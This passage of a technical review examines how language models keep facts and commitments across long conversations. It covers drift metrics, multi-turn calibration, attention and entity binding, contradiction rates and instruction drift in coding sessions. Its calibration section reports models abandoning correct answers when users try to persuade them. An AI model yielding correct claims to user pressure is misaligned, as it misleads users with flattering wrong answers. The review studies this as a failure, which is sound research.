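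These measurements all use task success as the outcome. Uncertainty is reasonable when a model has received only four of six pieces, and a jump in entropy may mean that the latest piece doesn't fit its previous attempt. An assistant may ignore turn 4 without any such uncertainty. Even in the earlier dilution example, where a half-ignored commitment moved the decisive word to 50/50, average entropy rose by only 0.0018 nats, less than a tenth of ERGO's lowest threshold.

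A reset could even cause a contradiction. ERGO builds the new prompt from the user's messages and leaves out the assistant's, a limitation Khalid and colleagues acknowledge. In the museum chat, the assistant wrote the closing day and the promise about nuts. Unless the traveller had repeated them, a reset in turn 37 would delete both just before the assistant planned Monday.

### Distance from a reference model

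Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measure drift as KL divergence from GPT-4.1. They chose GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for a model that keeps to the user's goal. If $q_t$ is the tested model's distribution at turn $t$ and $p_t$ is GPT-4.1's, both given the same conversation, then drift is

$$D_t = D(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

The measured conversations were of two kinds. In the first, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed constraints, such as three bullet points and a formal tone, while new instructions worked against those constraints, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. The second kind came from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations about shopping and flights, with the tested model playing a customer who had a goal. In some runs, the researchers restated the goal or the constraints at two fixed turns.

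Many people expect drift to grow as a conversation gets longer. Dongre and colleagues propose that it settles around a stable level, and they describe its movement with a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium $D^*$ is the level at which the expected change is zero. Fitting a straight line to the changes, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, gives the estimate $D^* = -a/b$. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, $a$ was 15.507 and $b$ was −1.049, so the estimated equilibrium was 14.8.

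They read the negative slope as a restoring force that pulls drift back when it gets too high, but noise alone also produces a negative slope. If each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around 15, a turn at 20 would be followed by an average change of −5, and a turn at 12 by an average change of +3. The slope would be exactly −1, and the line would explain half the variance in the changes. In the fits without reminders, GPT-4.1 and the 70B model had slopes of −0.957 and −1.049, and both lines explained 49.4% of the variance. The results are consistent with drift that doesn't grow over eight turns, but they give little evidence of a restoring force.

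One fit contradicts the theory. Llama 3.1 8B with reminders had a slope of −2.444. Under the fitted line, a deviation of 1 from the equilibrium would become −1.444 on the next turn and 2.085 on the turn after that, so drift would swing further from the equilibrium each turn instead of settling there.

Two of the fitted equilibria are also hard to reconcile with the paper's text. Dongre and colleagues justify their choice of reference partly by stating that GPT-4.1's divergence from itself stays below 0.05 over ten turns, but its fitted equilibrium is 1.813 without reminders and 0.594 with them. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0, so values this large must come from differences between the texts the two copies received or from the way the researchers estimated the divergence. With reminders, the equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for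 the 70B model, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

The τ-bench averages fall with reminders. Dongre and colleagues also asked o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's profile, goal and situation.

| Model | KL without reminders | KL with reminders | Rating without reminders | Rating with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.827 | 5.392 | 2.837 | 3.302 |
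| Qwen 2 7B | 6.818 | 6.378 | 2.855 | 3.375 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.877 | 6.065 | 2.686 | 3.422 |

For the 70B model, KL fell by 11.8% while the rating rose by 27.4%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since KL has no upper limit and the rating scale starts at 1. But the rating rose by 0.74 of a possible 4 points while the model remained almost as far from GPT-4.1 as before. The reminder probably changed a few important decisions, such as which flight the customer asked for, but left most of the wording, which KL also measures, unchanged. Another table in the paper gives the 70B model a KL of 0.25 without reminders and 0.21 with them, and ratings of 4.4 and 4.6. These values differ greatly from the τ-bench averages, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

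A more basic problem is that KL divergence requires two distributions over the same tokens, but Llama, Qwen and GPT-4.1 divide text into different tokens. Dongre and colleagues define the measure and describe the experiments without explaining how they matched the vocabularies. They write that they compare full distributions, but according to Khalid and colleagues, OpenAI's API returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Anyone using that API would have to choose a probability for every other token. Choosing 0 can make the divergence infinite, and choosing a very small number can make it very large.

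This might explain why the values are so high. If the unit is nats, a divergence of 15 means GPT-4.1 typically gave the tested model's tokens a probability below one in three million. That is implausible for two fluent models rewriting the same passage.

Even a perfectly computed divergence would not reliably indicate broken commitments. If both models ignore turn 4 and propose the museum, the divergence at that word is small. If only GPT-4.1 ignores turn 4, the divergence rises because the tested model got the plan right.

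### Confidence over several turns

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, compute it separately for each turn $T$:

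$$\text{ECE@}T = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\big|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$ at that turn, and $N$ is the total. Their basic confidence score is the exponential of the average log probability of the answer's tokens, which equals 1 divided by the answer's perplexity. Evaluating this score therefore directly tests a per-step signal.

In one study, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. On one set of trivia questions, the calibration error rose from 6.4 percentage points at the first turn to 26.4 at the second, mostly because the model became overconfident. Across three sets of questions, the model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence increased.

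When a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, it abandons a claim it made a turn earlier, so this outcome is closer to a cross-turn contradiction than task success is. Some of these changes may be open revisions, such as "You're right, I was mistaken", which aren't contradictions. The study scores whether each answer is correct and doesn't separate open revisions from contradictions.

Zhang and colleagues also computed the probability of the later answers given only the original question, leaving out the attempts at persuasion. Llama's error was then only 8.1 points at the second turn and 9.4 at the fifth, so much of the overconfidence came from the added conversation. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, whose second-turn error fell from 33.4 to 24.7. These results give some support for computing a reply's probability both with and without particular earlier turns. But removing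 the whole conversation would also remove legitimate corrections and any commitments the reply should respect.

Misleading text can have the same effect even when no one is trying to persuade the model. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found that correct information in the context improved both accuracy and confidence, while misleading information often led to confident wrong answers. They detected unreliable answers better by applying a small classifier to the model's internal activity at tokens selected using token-level uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar add-on and reduced Llama's second-turn error on the trivia questions to 2.3 points.

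A confidence score can have low calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If 60% of answers are correct, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 produces a calibration error of 0 but doesn't show which answers are wrong. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the scale Zhang and colleagues use, where lower is better, giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 25. Their add-on improved the Brier score from 22.2 to 20.0, a much smaller improvement than the one in calibration error.

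Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, studied conversations in which the user is helpful. Each turn adds another true hint about a hidden object or city, or about the answer to a quiz question. Confidence should match accuracy at every stage and rise as the hints accumulate. For the first requirement, they divide conversations into $B$ stages and compute

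$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

InfoECE compares only average confidence with average accuracy at each stage, so overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. If half the answers at a stage are right, and the model assigns a confidence of 0 to the right answers and 1 to the wrong ones, both averages are 0.5 and the gap is 0.

For the second requirement, they use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation. It is the number of pairs in which confidence rose minus the number in which it fell, divided by the total number of pairs. Confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 give five rises and one fall, so τ is 0.67.

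For most of the methods they tested, the researchers asked the model an extra question. For P(True), they asked whether its answer was correct and used the probability of the reply "True". For P(Sufficient), which they introduced, they asked whether the hints so far established that this answer was the only correct one. In the city game with Llama 3.1 70B, InfoECE was 80.0 percentage points for P(True) and 5.3 for P(Sufficient), while τ was 0.03 and 0.82, respectively. Asking what the conversation supports sometimes gave a much better signal than asking whether the answer is true, though P(Sufficient) wasn't best in every case.

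Confidence can also rise just because a conversation gets longer. To test this, the researchers replaced a hint with an empty exchange in which one side asks "Is this a valid hint?" and the other says "Yes." In the city game with Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) rose from 73.6% to 85.4% after the empty exchange, slightly more than after a real hint. P(Sufficient) did better with the 70B model, falling from 14.3% to 3.0% after the empty exchange. With Qwen2.5 72B, however, P(Sufficient) fell by 13 points after a real hint, about as much as after the empty exchange.

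The outcome in this study was whether the model guessed correctly. The hints also agreed with one another, so the results don't show what happens to confidence when a reply breaks a commitment.

### Judging a whole task

Agents are models that use software tools over many steps to finish a task, and a mistake in one step can spoil all the later ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should assess how reliable an agent's whole run is, as well as how confident it is at each turn. This raises the question of how to combine signals from many turns into one number.

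In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on tool-use tasks and on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms. A run counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's checks. They calculated several confidence scores from the token probabilities of each action and combined each score over the run by taking its mean, minimum, first or last value. They then calculated the AUROC, which measures how often a successful run had a higher score than a failed one.

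Of 240 combinations of scoring method, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning failed runs tended to look more confident than successful ones. Many samples were small and the 95% intervals were often wide, but in 21 combinations the whole interval was below 0.5. About 6 would be expected by chance if none of the scores carried any information and the combinations were independent. The AUROC also depended heavily on how scores were combined across turns. For one model on the telecom tasks, using the first turn's score instead of the mean changed it from 0.73 to 0.23.

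| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.628 |
| Asking the model to judge its own run | 0.691 |
| Comparing the types of action across repeated runs | 0.705 |
| Comparing the final messages of repeated runs with NLI | 0.603 |

These averages are somewhat inflated because Bouchard and Chauhan chose the best-scoring version of each method for every model and task set after seeing the results. The NLI method checks for contradictions only between the final messages of separate attempts at the same task, so, like semantic entropy, it can miss a commitment that every attempt ignores.

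Combining signals may help detect failures. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a classifier that used 14 uncertainty measures from completed runs detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for a Gemma model and 0.71 for a Qwen model. In the same study, intervening at a random step in successful runs lowered their scores by up to 0.14 on average for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. A monitor that resets or corrects a conversation whenever uncertainty rises could therefore damage conversations that were going well.

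The warning may also come too late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that uncertainty clearly separated failed runs from successful ones near the end but was of limited use for predicting failure earlier. Agents often abandon one line of search and try another, so uncertainty halfway through doesn't necessarily mean a run will fail.

*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that the most suspicious step in each failed run scored high for repetition (0.981 on average) and lack of progress (0.883 on average). Software can detect either one only by comparing a step with earlier ones. Repetition is relatively easy to find because the steps look alike. The Monday plan in turn 38 looks nothing like the statement about opening days in turn 4, so finding that conflict requires comparing what the two turns mean.

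## How do language models keep track of facts stated earlier?

Facts stated earlier in a conversation exist only in its text and in the numbers the language model computes from that text. The model keeps no running list of them. When the assistant writes the Monday plan in turn 38, the closing day given in turn 4 affects the plan only if the model retrieves the numbers computed from that turn, and the software does not guarantee that it will.

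### How information gets from turn 4 to turn 38

A Transformer represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates that vector in each layer. These vectors are called activations. In the first layers, the vector for "closed" represents little more than the word itself. Later layers can add the information that the word describes the museum.

Attention is the operation that moves information from one token to another. At the current position $t$, the model computes a query vector $q_t$. Every position $s$ up to that point has a key vector $k_s$ and a value vector $v_s$. The model compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to combine the values:

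$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The model adds the result $o_t$ to what it has computed for the current position. If the tokens of turn 4 get weights near 0, the closing day contributes almost nothing to $o_t$.

The weights also depend on how much other text there is. Suppose one token in turn 4 scores 5 points higher than every other token, and the others all score the same. With 1,000 other tokens, its weight is $e^5/(e^5 + 1000) \approx 0.13$. With 10,000, its weight falls to about 0.015, and it would need a lead of 7.3 points to get back to 0.13. Trained models can produce much larger leads, but in a longer conversation a relevant token always shares the total weight with more tokens.

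Each layer does this several times in parallel, using attention heads that each have their own queries, keys and values. Few heads seem to specialise in fetching distant facts. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that fewer than 5% of heads did most of this fetching. When they disabled those retrieval heads, models failed to find the relevant information and made up answers. Disabling the same number of other heads did not have this effect.

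Attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones. Suppose turn 4 of a conversation includes "The museum is closed on Mondays". The model computes the activations for "museum" before it reaches "closed", so they contain nothing about closing days. To use the fact in turn 38, the model has to draw on the words after "museum" in that sentence.

The model also can't change its activations for turn 4 later. If the traveller writes in turn 20 that the museum now opens on Mondays, both versions are available in turn 38, and the model has to favour the newer one.

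### Which closing day belongs to which place

By turn 38, a museum, a castle and a covered market may have come up in the chat, each with its own closing day. Retrieving "Mondays" only helps if the model also tracks which place closes that day, a problem researchers call binding.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models keep track of facts stated earlier, mainly using LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They typically told the model that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked it to name the city Bob lives in.

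They proposed that the model marks each person and the matching country with the same internal tag, a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's tag. In their account, the activations for a country $a$ in the $k$-th pair are a simple sum:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first vector represents the country, and the second is the tag. The activations for people have the same form.

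To test this, they changed the activations without changing the text. When they replaced the activations for Alice's country with activations from a passage about a different country, the model's answers about Alice changed and its answers about Bob didn't. They then estimated the difference between the first tag and the second by averaging over many passages. Adding this difference to one country's activations and subtracting it from the other's should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

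| Change to the activations | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| swap both | 97% | 99% |

Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 97% or higher. This is strong evidence that the tags determine the answer, because swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs. A model can therefore have the right text in its context and still connect the wrong facts.

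The passages in this test contained only two pairs. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from the two families they examined, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that one part of the activations encodes the order in which people or things appear and affects which attribute the model assigns to each. Order works well as a label for two items, but it's less obvious that it would work for the fourteenth place in a long chat about a city trip.

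### What happens when the list gets long

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists on nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found three ways a model retrieves an answer. It can use the position of the right clause in the list, look for the clause containing the word in the question, or follow a pointer that leads directly to the answer.

Models need the pointer because tokens can't attend to later tokens. If the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the activations for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later. The model has to find the clause about tea and produce a pointer to "Tim" before it can retrieve the name.

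To separate the three, the researchers ran a model on two texts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Researchers took the activations at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieved its answer, and copied them into the run on the first text. The model's new answer shows what information those activations contained.

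| Information in the copied activations | Answer on the first text |
|---|---|
| "the second clause" | jam |
| "the clause about Ann" | ale |
| "the word *pie*" | pie |

In lists of 20 clauses, position almost completely determined the answer when the copied position was at the start or end of the list. In the middle, it determined only about 20% of answers in the smallest model. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the right position, as if the model encoded position only approximately.

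Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula to predict the score that a model gives to the answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses indicated by position, by the word in the question and by the pointer. The first term is a bell curve around the right position, and the curve is wider when that position is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add to the score of exactly one clause, with a weight that also varies with the clause's place in the list.

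On one task with the smallest model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's real output, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.5 from giving every clause the same probability.

The researchers also put filler sentences between the clauses. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the smallest model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The word in the question also helped less. So in a long chat, a model might confuse the museum's closing day with that of a place mentioned nearby, rather than lose it completely. None of these experiments tested that in a real conversation.

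They also all ended with a direct question that named the person or thing to look up. In turn 38, the traveller asks only for a plan for Monday, and the assistant has to retrieve the closing day without being asked about it.

All of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Copying activations from one run to another requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most frontier models. Models released in 2026 may well use similar mechanisms, but these experiments can't establish whether they do.

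### Position and wording

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that weak positional information, combined with less help from the word in the question, could explain this. This is still a hypothesis because they didn't run Liu and colleagues' test.

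A similar pattern appeared in conversations with later models. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. The models based their answers too much on the first and last turns and neglected those in between.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one type of task, the last question contains a word such as "it" that refers to something from many turns earlier, while a similar item has come up more recently. Models often chose the recent one. Grok 4.5 did best on these tasks with 78.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.9%. These errors have more to do with recent distractors than with facts being in the middle of the input, so we can't tell from them whether the original effect persists in 2026 models.

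Wording also affects how easily a model finds an earlier fact. In ordinary retrieval tests, the question often repeats words from the sentence that answers it, which makes the sentence easier to find. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) removed most of this overlap in *NoLiMa*. For example, a model had to work out who had been to Dresden from a sentence about a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models they tested, which are now more than a year old, scored less than half as high as they did on short texts.

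Conversations contain many facts of this kind. In one of the tasks by Ye and colleagues, the user mentions in turn 2 that there is cat hair all over the couch. After more than forty turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten flowers for the living room and bedroom, and suggests lilies. Lilies have no obvious connection with the couch. To answer safely, a model has to infer from the hair that a cat lives in the home and know that lilies are poisonous to cats.

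### Finding a fact and using it

The assistant may have failed to retrieve the museum's closing day when it made its Monday plan, or it may have retrieved the day and not acted on it. Asking "When is the museum closed?" in turn 39 doesn't distinguish these cases, because the question names the museum and asks about closing, which makes the fact much easier to find than it was during planning. Comparing probabilities with and without turn 4 doesn't distinguish them either, because the closing day may have no effect on the plan in either case.

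A better test is to repeat the fact right before the model needs it. Laban and colleagues did something close to this in one version of their split-instruction test, which ERGO later borrowed. They added a final message that restated all the pieces of the instruction. The scores below are averages over four tasks.

| How the model received the pieces | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| all in a single message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
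| one per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| one per turn, then all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating every fact in the last message recovered only about half of the loss, 47% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for GPT-4o. Even these figures probably exaggerate the importance of retrieval, because the last message also gave the models another attempt.

In the study, models often proposed a full solution before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that first attempt. In the museum chat, the assistant might have drafted an itinerary in turn 3 with a museum visit on Monday. By turn 38, it could be relying on that draft instead of the closing day it mentioned in turn 4.

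Across all 15 models and six tasks, performance dropped by an average of 39% when the researchers split an instruction into pieces and sent them one at a time. The splitting itself did little harm, because putting the same pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance. The distance between turns can't be the main cause of the drop either, because scores fell even with only two pieces.

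Much of the drop came from inconsistency between runs. The researchers repeated each conversation ten times and compared the best runs (90th percentile of scores) with the worst (10th percentile). Scores in the best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model might therefore use a fact correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, with the same instruction. Setting the randomness of both the model and the simulated user to zero still left a gap of around 30 points.

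The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got worse by about as much as the other models. This may have changed since. Ye and colleagues tested five newer model families with and without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning raised the overall score of each by 7 to 14 points.

In their cat task, Grok 4.5 found a fact but didn't fully apply it. It recalled that the user had a cat and recognised that lilies are toxic to cats, yet it recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them. This may be partly because it didn't know those flowers were toxic. Either way, reminding the model about the cat would not have been enough to prevent the mistake.

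On the tasks that require remembering a fact like this, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 71.2%, and Grok 4.5 scored 48.9%. An answer gets no credit if it makes the central mistake, such as recommending a flower that could kill the cat.

Revised facts cause a different problem. In another task, a monthly price goes from 99 to 79 to 129 and back to 99, and the user then asks for the full price list. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes gave an old value, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the old numbers in the model's own earlier replies. On tasks with repeated revisions, Gemini scored 53.8% and Grok 4.5 scored 90.0%. Gemini was much better at remembering facts mentioned in passing, scoring 68.0% to Grok's 48.9%.

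Removing the assistant's earlier replies from the conversation reduced errors about revised values. But keeping them helped models retain facts mentioned in passing, possibly because the assistant had repeated some of those facts. So ERGO's resets, which drop the assistant's replies, would involve a trade-off.

### How often do models contradict themselves?

The answer depends heavily on how researchers choose the conversations. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) adapts MultiChallenge, a text benchmark, to spoken conversations of three to eight turns. Its Self Coherence category tests whether a model contradicts its earlier facts, opinions or persona without a good reason. A common failure is abandoning a correct answer because the user questions it.

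Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest overall score, passing 54.65% of all tasks. It passed either 41.0% or 49.6% of the Self Coherence tasks, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. The tables disagree about whether Self Coherence contains 83 conversations and another category 117, or the reverse. The percentages fit whole numbers of conversations only if the two labels are swapped in one of the tables.

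The benchmark includes only conversations in which contributors kept talking to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it failed, so these numbers don't mean that the tested model contradicts itself in half of ordinary conversations. Each tested model also received a fixed history, so the earlier statements it had to stay consistent with usually came from a different model.

Self Coherence scores were lower in longer conversations, falling from 33.3% in those with little user audio to 20.0% in those with three to five minutes of it. The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, and none of the tested models dates from 2026.

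Ye and colleagues labelled 1,875 real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, with the help of a language model. They found a substantial problem in 1,354 of them (72.2%), and 643 of those involved one of the six kinds of failure in their benchmark, such as forgetting a constraint or using an outdated value. These failures therefore occur outside artificial tests. But we can't use the audit to estimate how common contradictions are, because the conversations came from a pool that the company had already filtered for likely problems, and self-contradiction wasn't a separate category.

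Their benchmark has a similar limitation. GPT-5.5 scored highest, meeting every requirement in only 41.1% of its answers, but the researchers selected the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because models found them difficult.

The closest measure to a contradiction rate for 2026 models comes from a study of interactive fiction, *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 12 models continued stories for up to 20 steps, and each model received the complete story so far at every step. Six were frontier models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six were Qwen models, mostly older and smaller. The researchers did not select stories for failure.

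A contradiction counted only if a new passage conflicted with a fact established earlier, both passages described the same point in time, and nothing in the story explained the change. Three language models judged each step by majority vote. The published counts add up to 464 contradictory stories out of 3,024 planned for the frontier group, or about 15%. This is only a rough estimate, because the judges disagreed with human readers on about one story in seven, and some stories stopped early for technical reasons.

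The results also varied widely between models. Averaged over the 20 steps, 99.0% of GPT-5.6-sol's stories were still free of contradictions, the best result of the 12 models. A model can score high partly by writing stories in which little happens, since that leaves fewer facts to contradict. When the researchers gave each minor character a separate agent, frontier models wrote much more eventful stories, but their consistency fell by 2.7 points.

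Stopping at step 10 would have missed 56.1% of the first contradictions found by step 20 in the frontier group and 36.9% in the Qwen group. If the risk had been the same at every step, about 48% of the frontier group's first contradictions would have come after step 10, so the frontier result suggests that risk increases moderately as the story gets longer. Many Qwen stories ended early and had fewer chances to go wrong later, so the lower Qwen figure doesn't mean that risk fell over time.

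Conflicts about time were the most common type, at 31.0% of first contradictions in the frontier group. Conflicts about facts of the story world made up 18.9% and usually appeared later, around step 13. Across all 12 models, the judges traced 67 of these world-fact conflicts to a particular source. In 63 cases, the source was an earlier passage the model had written itself, as with the museum.

The full story was always available to the models, so missing text can't explain these contradictions. Chen and colleagues also gave the models a structured summary of the current state, covering the characters' conditions, relationships and other lasting facts. This changed the frontier models' consistency by only 0.3 points (95% interval −1.3 to 2.0). However, the system never checked new passages against the summary.

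## How well do models keep commitments about their own behaviour?

To find a factual contradiction, a checker needs two statements that cannot both be true, but often no later statement contradicts a broken promise. If an assistant promises to keep every answer under 100 words and then writes 140, no sentence in the long answer conflicts with the promise. If it promises to remind the traveller to book train tickets and never does, there is no sentence to examine. An assistant can also break a promise through tone, for example by agreeing to stay neutral between two hotels and then describing one with far more enthusiasm.

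A test for a promise has to specify when the promise applies and what counts as keeping it.

| Promise | When it applies | Test |
|---|---|---|
| under 100 words | every answer | count the words |
| no nuts | every meal or snack the assistant suggests | work out the ingredients |
| a reminder about tickets | before the booking deadline | check the date and look for the reminder |
| stay neutral | every answer that mentions the hotels | ask a judge |

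Counting words takes one line of code. A search for "nut" is just as easy to write, but it wrongly flags doughnuts and nutmeg and misses marzipan, which contains almonds. A person or another language model has to judge neutrality, and may have to read several answers together because each one might favour the same hotel only slightly.

A promise about every answer also has many chances to fail. If an assistant has a 98% chance of keeping it in each answer, independently of the others, it has only a 49% chance of keeping it for 35 answers.

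### Drift within eight rounds

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wrote 100 system prompts, which are instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation, such as "Always reply in French". They paired each prompt with a probe question and a short program that scored the model's answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the program was a language detector.

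Two copies of the same model, with different system prompts, talked to each other for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with the probe question and had the model answer again. The probes were never part of the conversation itself, so they couldn't remind the model of its instruction.

In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, followed its system prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also gradually adopted the instructions in its conversation partner's system prompt. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its system prompt.

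Li and colleagues suspected that attention was part of the cause. They added up the attention weights that the model gives to the system prompt when it writes the token after position $t$:

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the system prompt, and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight on token $i$. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get a share of 0.10 at position 1,000 and 0.083 at position 1,200, whether or not a new turn had started in between. The measured share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

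The researchers caution that this shows "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay. The published plot also covers only 12 conversations and one of about a thousand attention heads in LLaMA2-7B, a much smaller model than the one in the drift experiment.

They then raised the share with a method called split-softmax, which replaces $\pi(t)$ with $\pi(t)^k$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on all other tokens. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. This made the 70B model follow its system prompt better but lowered its score on general-knowledge questions. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation worked better in later rounds, although the repetitions take up space.

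More attention to an instruction could improve compliance whatever caused the drift, so this doesn't show what caused it. The model may also have been imitating the text building up in the conversation, which would explain why it adopted its partner's instructions.

### Long coding sessions

In one session, a coding agent may take thousands of steps, such as opening a file or running a test. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions from 29 people who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. For their main comparison, they chose a Claude Code session of 9,643 steps and copied it at 12 points. They gave the copies to 23 models with an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They discarded each copy afterwards so the questions never affected the session.

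An assistant typically hedges on such a question in a fresh chat, but after the coding session many models named a favourite. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Each model also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the coding session, and it was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models.

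| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Opus 4.1 has almost no gap, but it scored lower after filler than Haiku did after the real session. The gap measures how much the session changed a model's answers, so a model that strays from the assistant style in both conditions looks stable. The comparison also cancels out any effect of length, so the gap would stay the same if attention decay lowered both scores equally.

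Most of the 23 models were also responding to a transcript that a different model had written. Naming a favourite language doesn't break a promise, since nobody had told the models not to name one.

A second test is closer to a behavioural commitment. The user asks for a single terminal command with no introduction or formatting, and a program checks the format. Across three sessions, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real session text than after filler. The request was in the latest message, so its distance from the reply can't explain the drop.

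Newer models often score close to 100% on strict formats. But on four formats that Ding and colleagues selected for their difficulty, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of trials late in real sessions. Almost all its failures were correct answers wrapped in code formatting.

Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5 had already drifted by the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and the drift declined slightly afterwards. Text from an unrelated session shifted its answers about as much as text from the session itself, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the particular history. The gap varied widely among recent models in tests from September 2026, at 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

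When a session gets too long, coding tools replace older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.019), so compaction neither reset the drift nor made it noticeably worse. However, this result comes from five personal questions, mostly about programming. They wouldn't show whether a summary had left out a particular promise, as ERGO's resets can.

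### What the conversation is about

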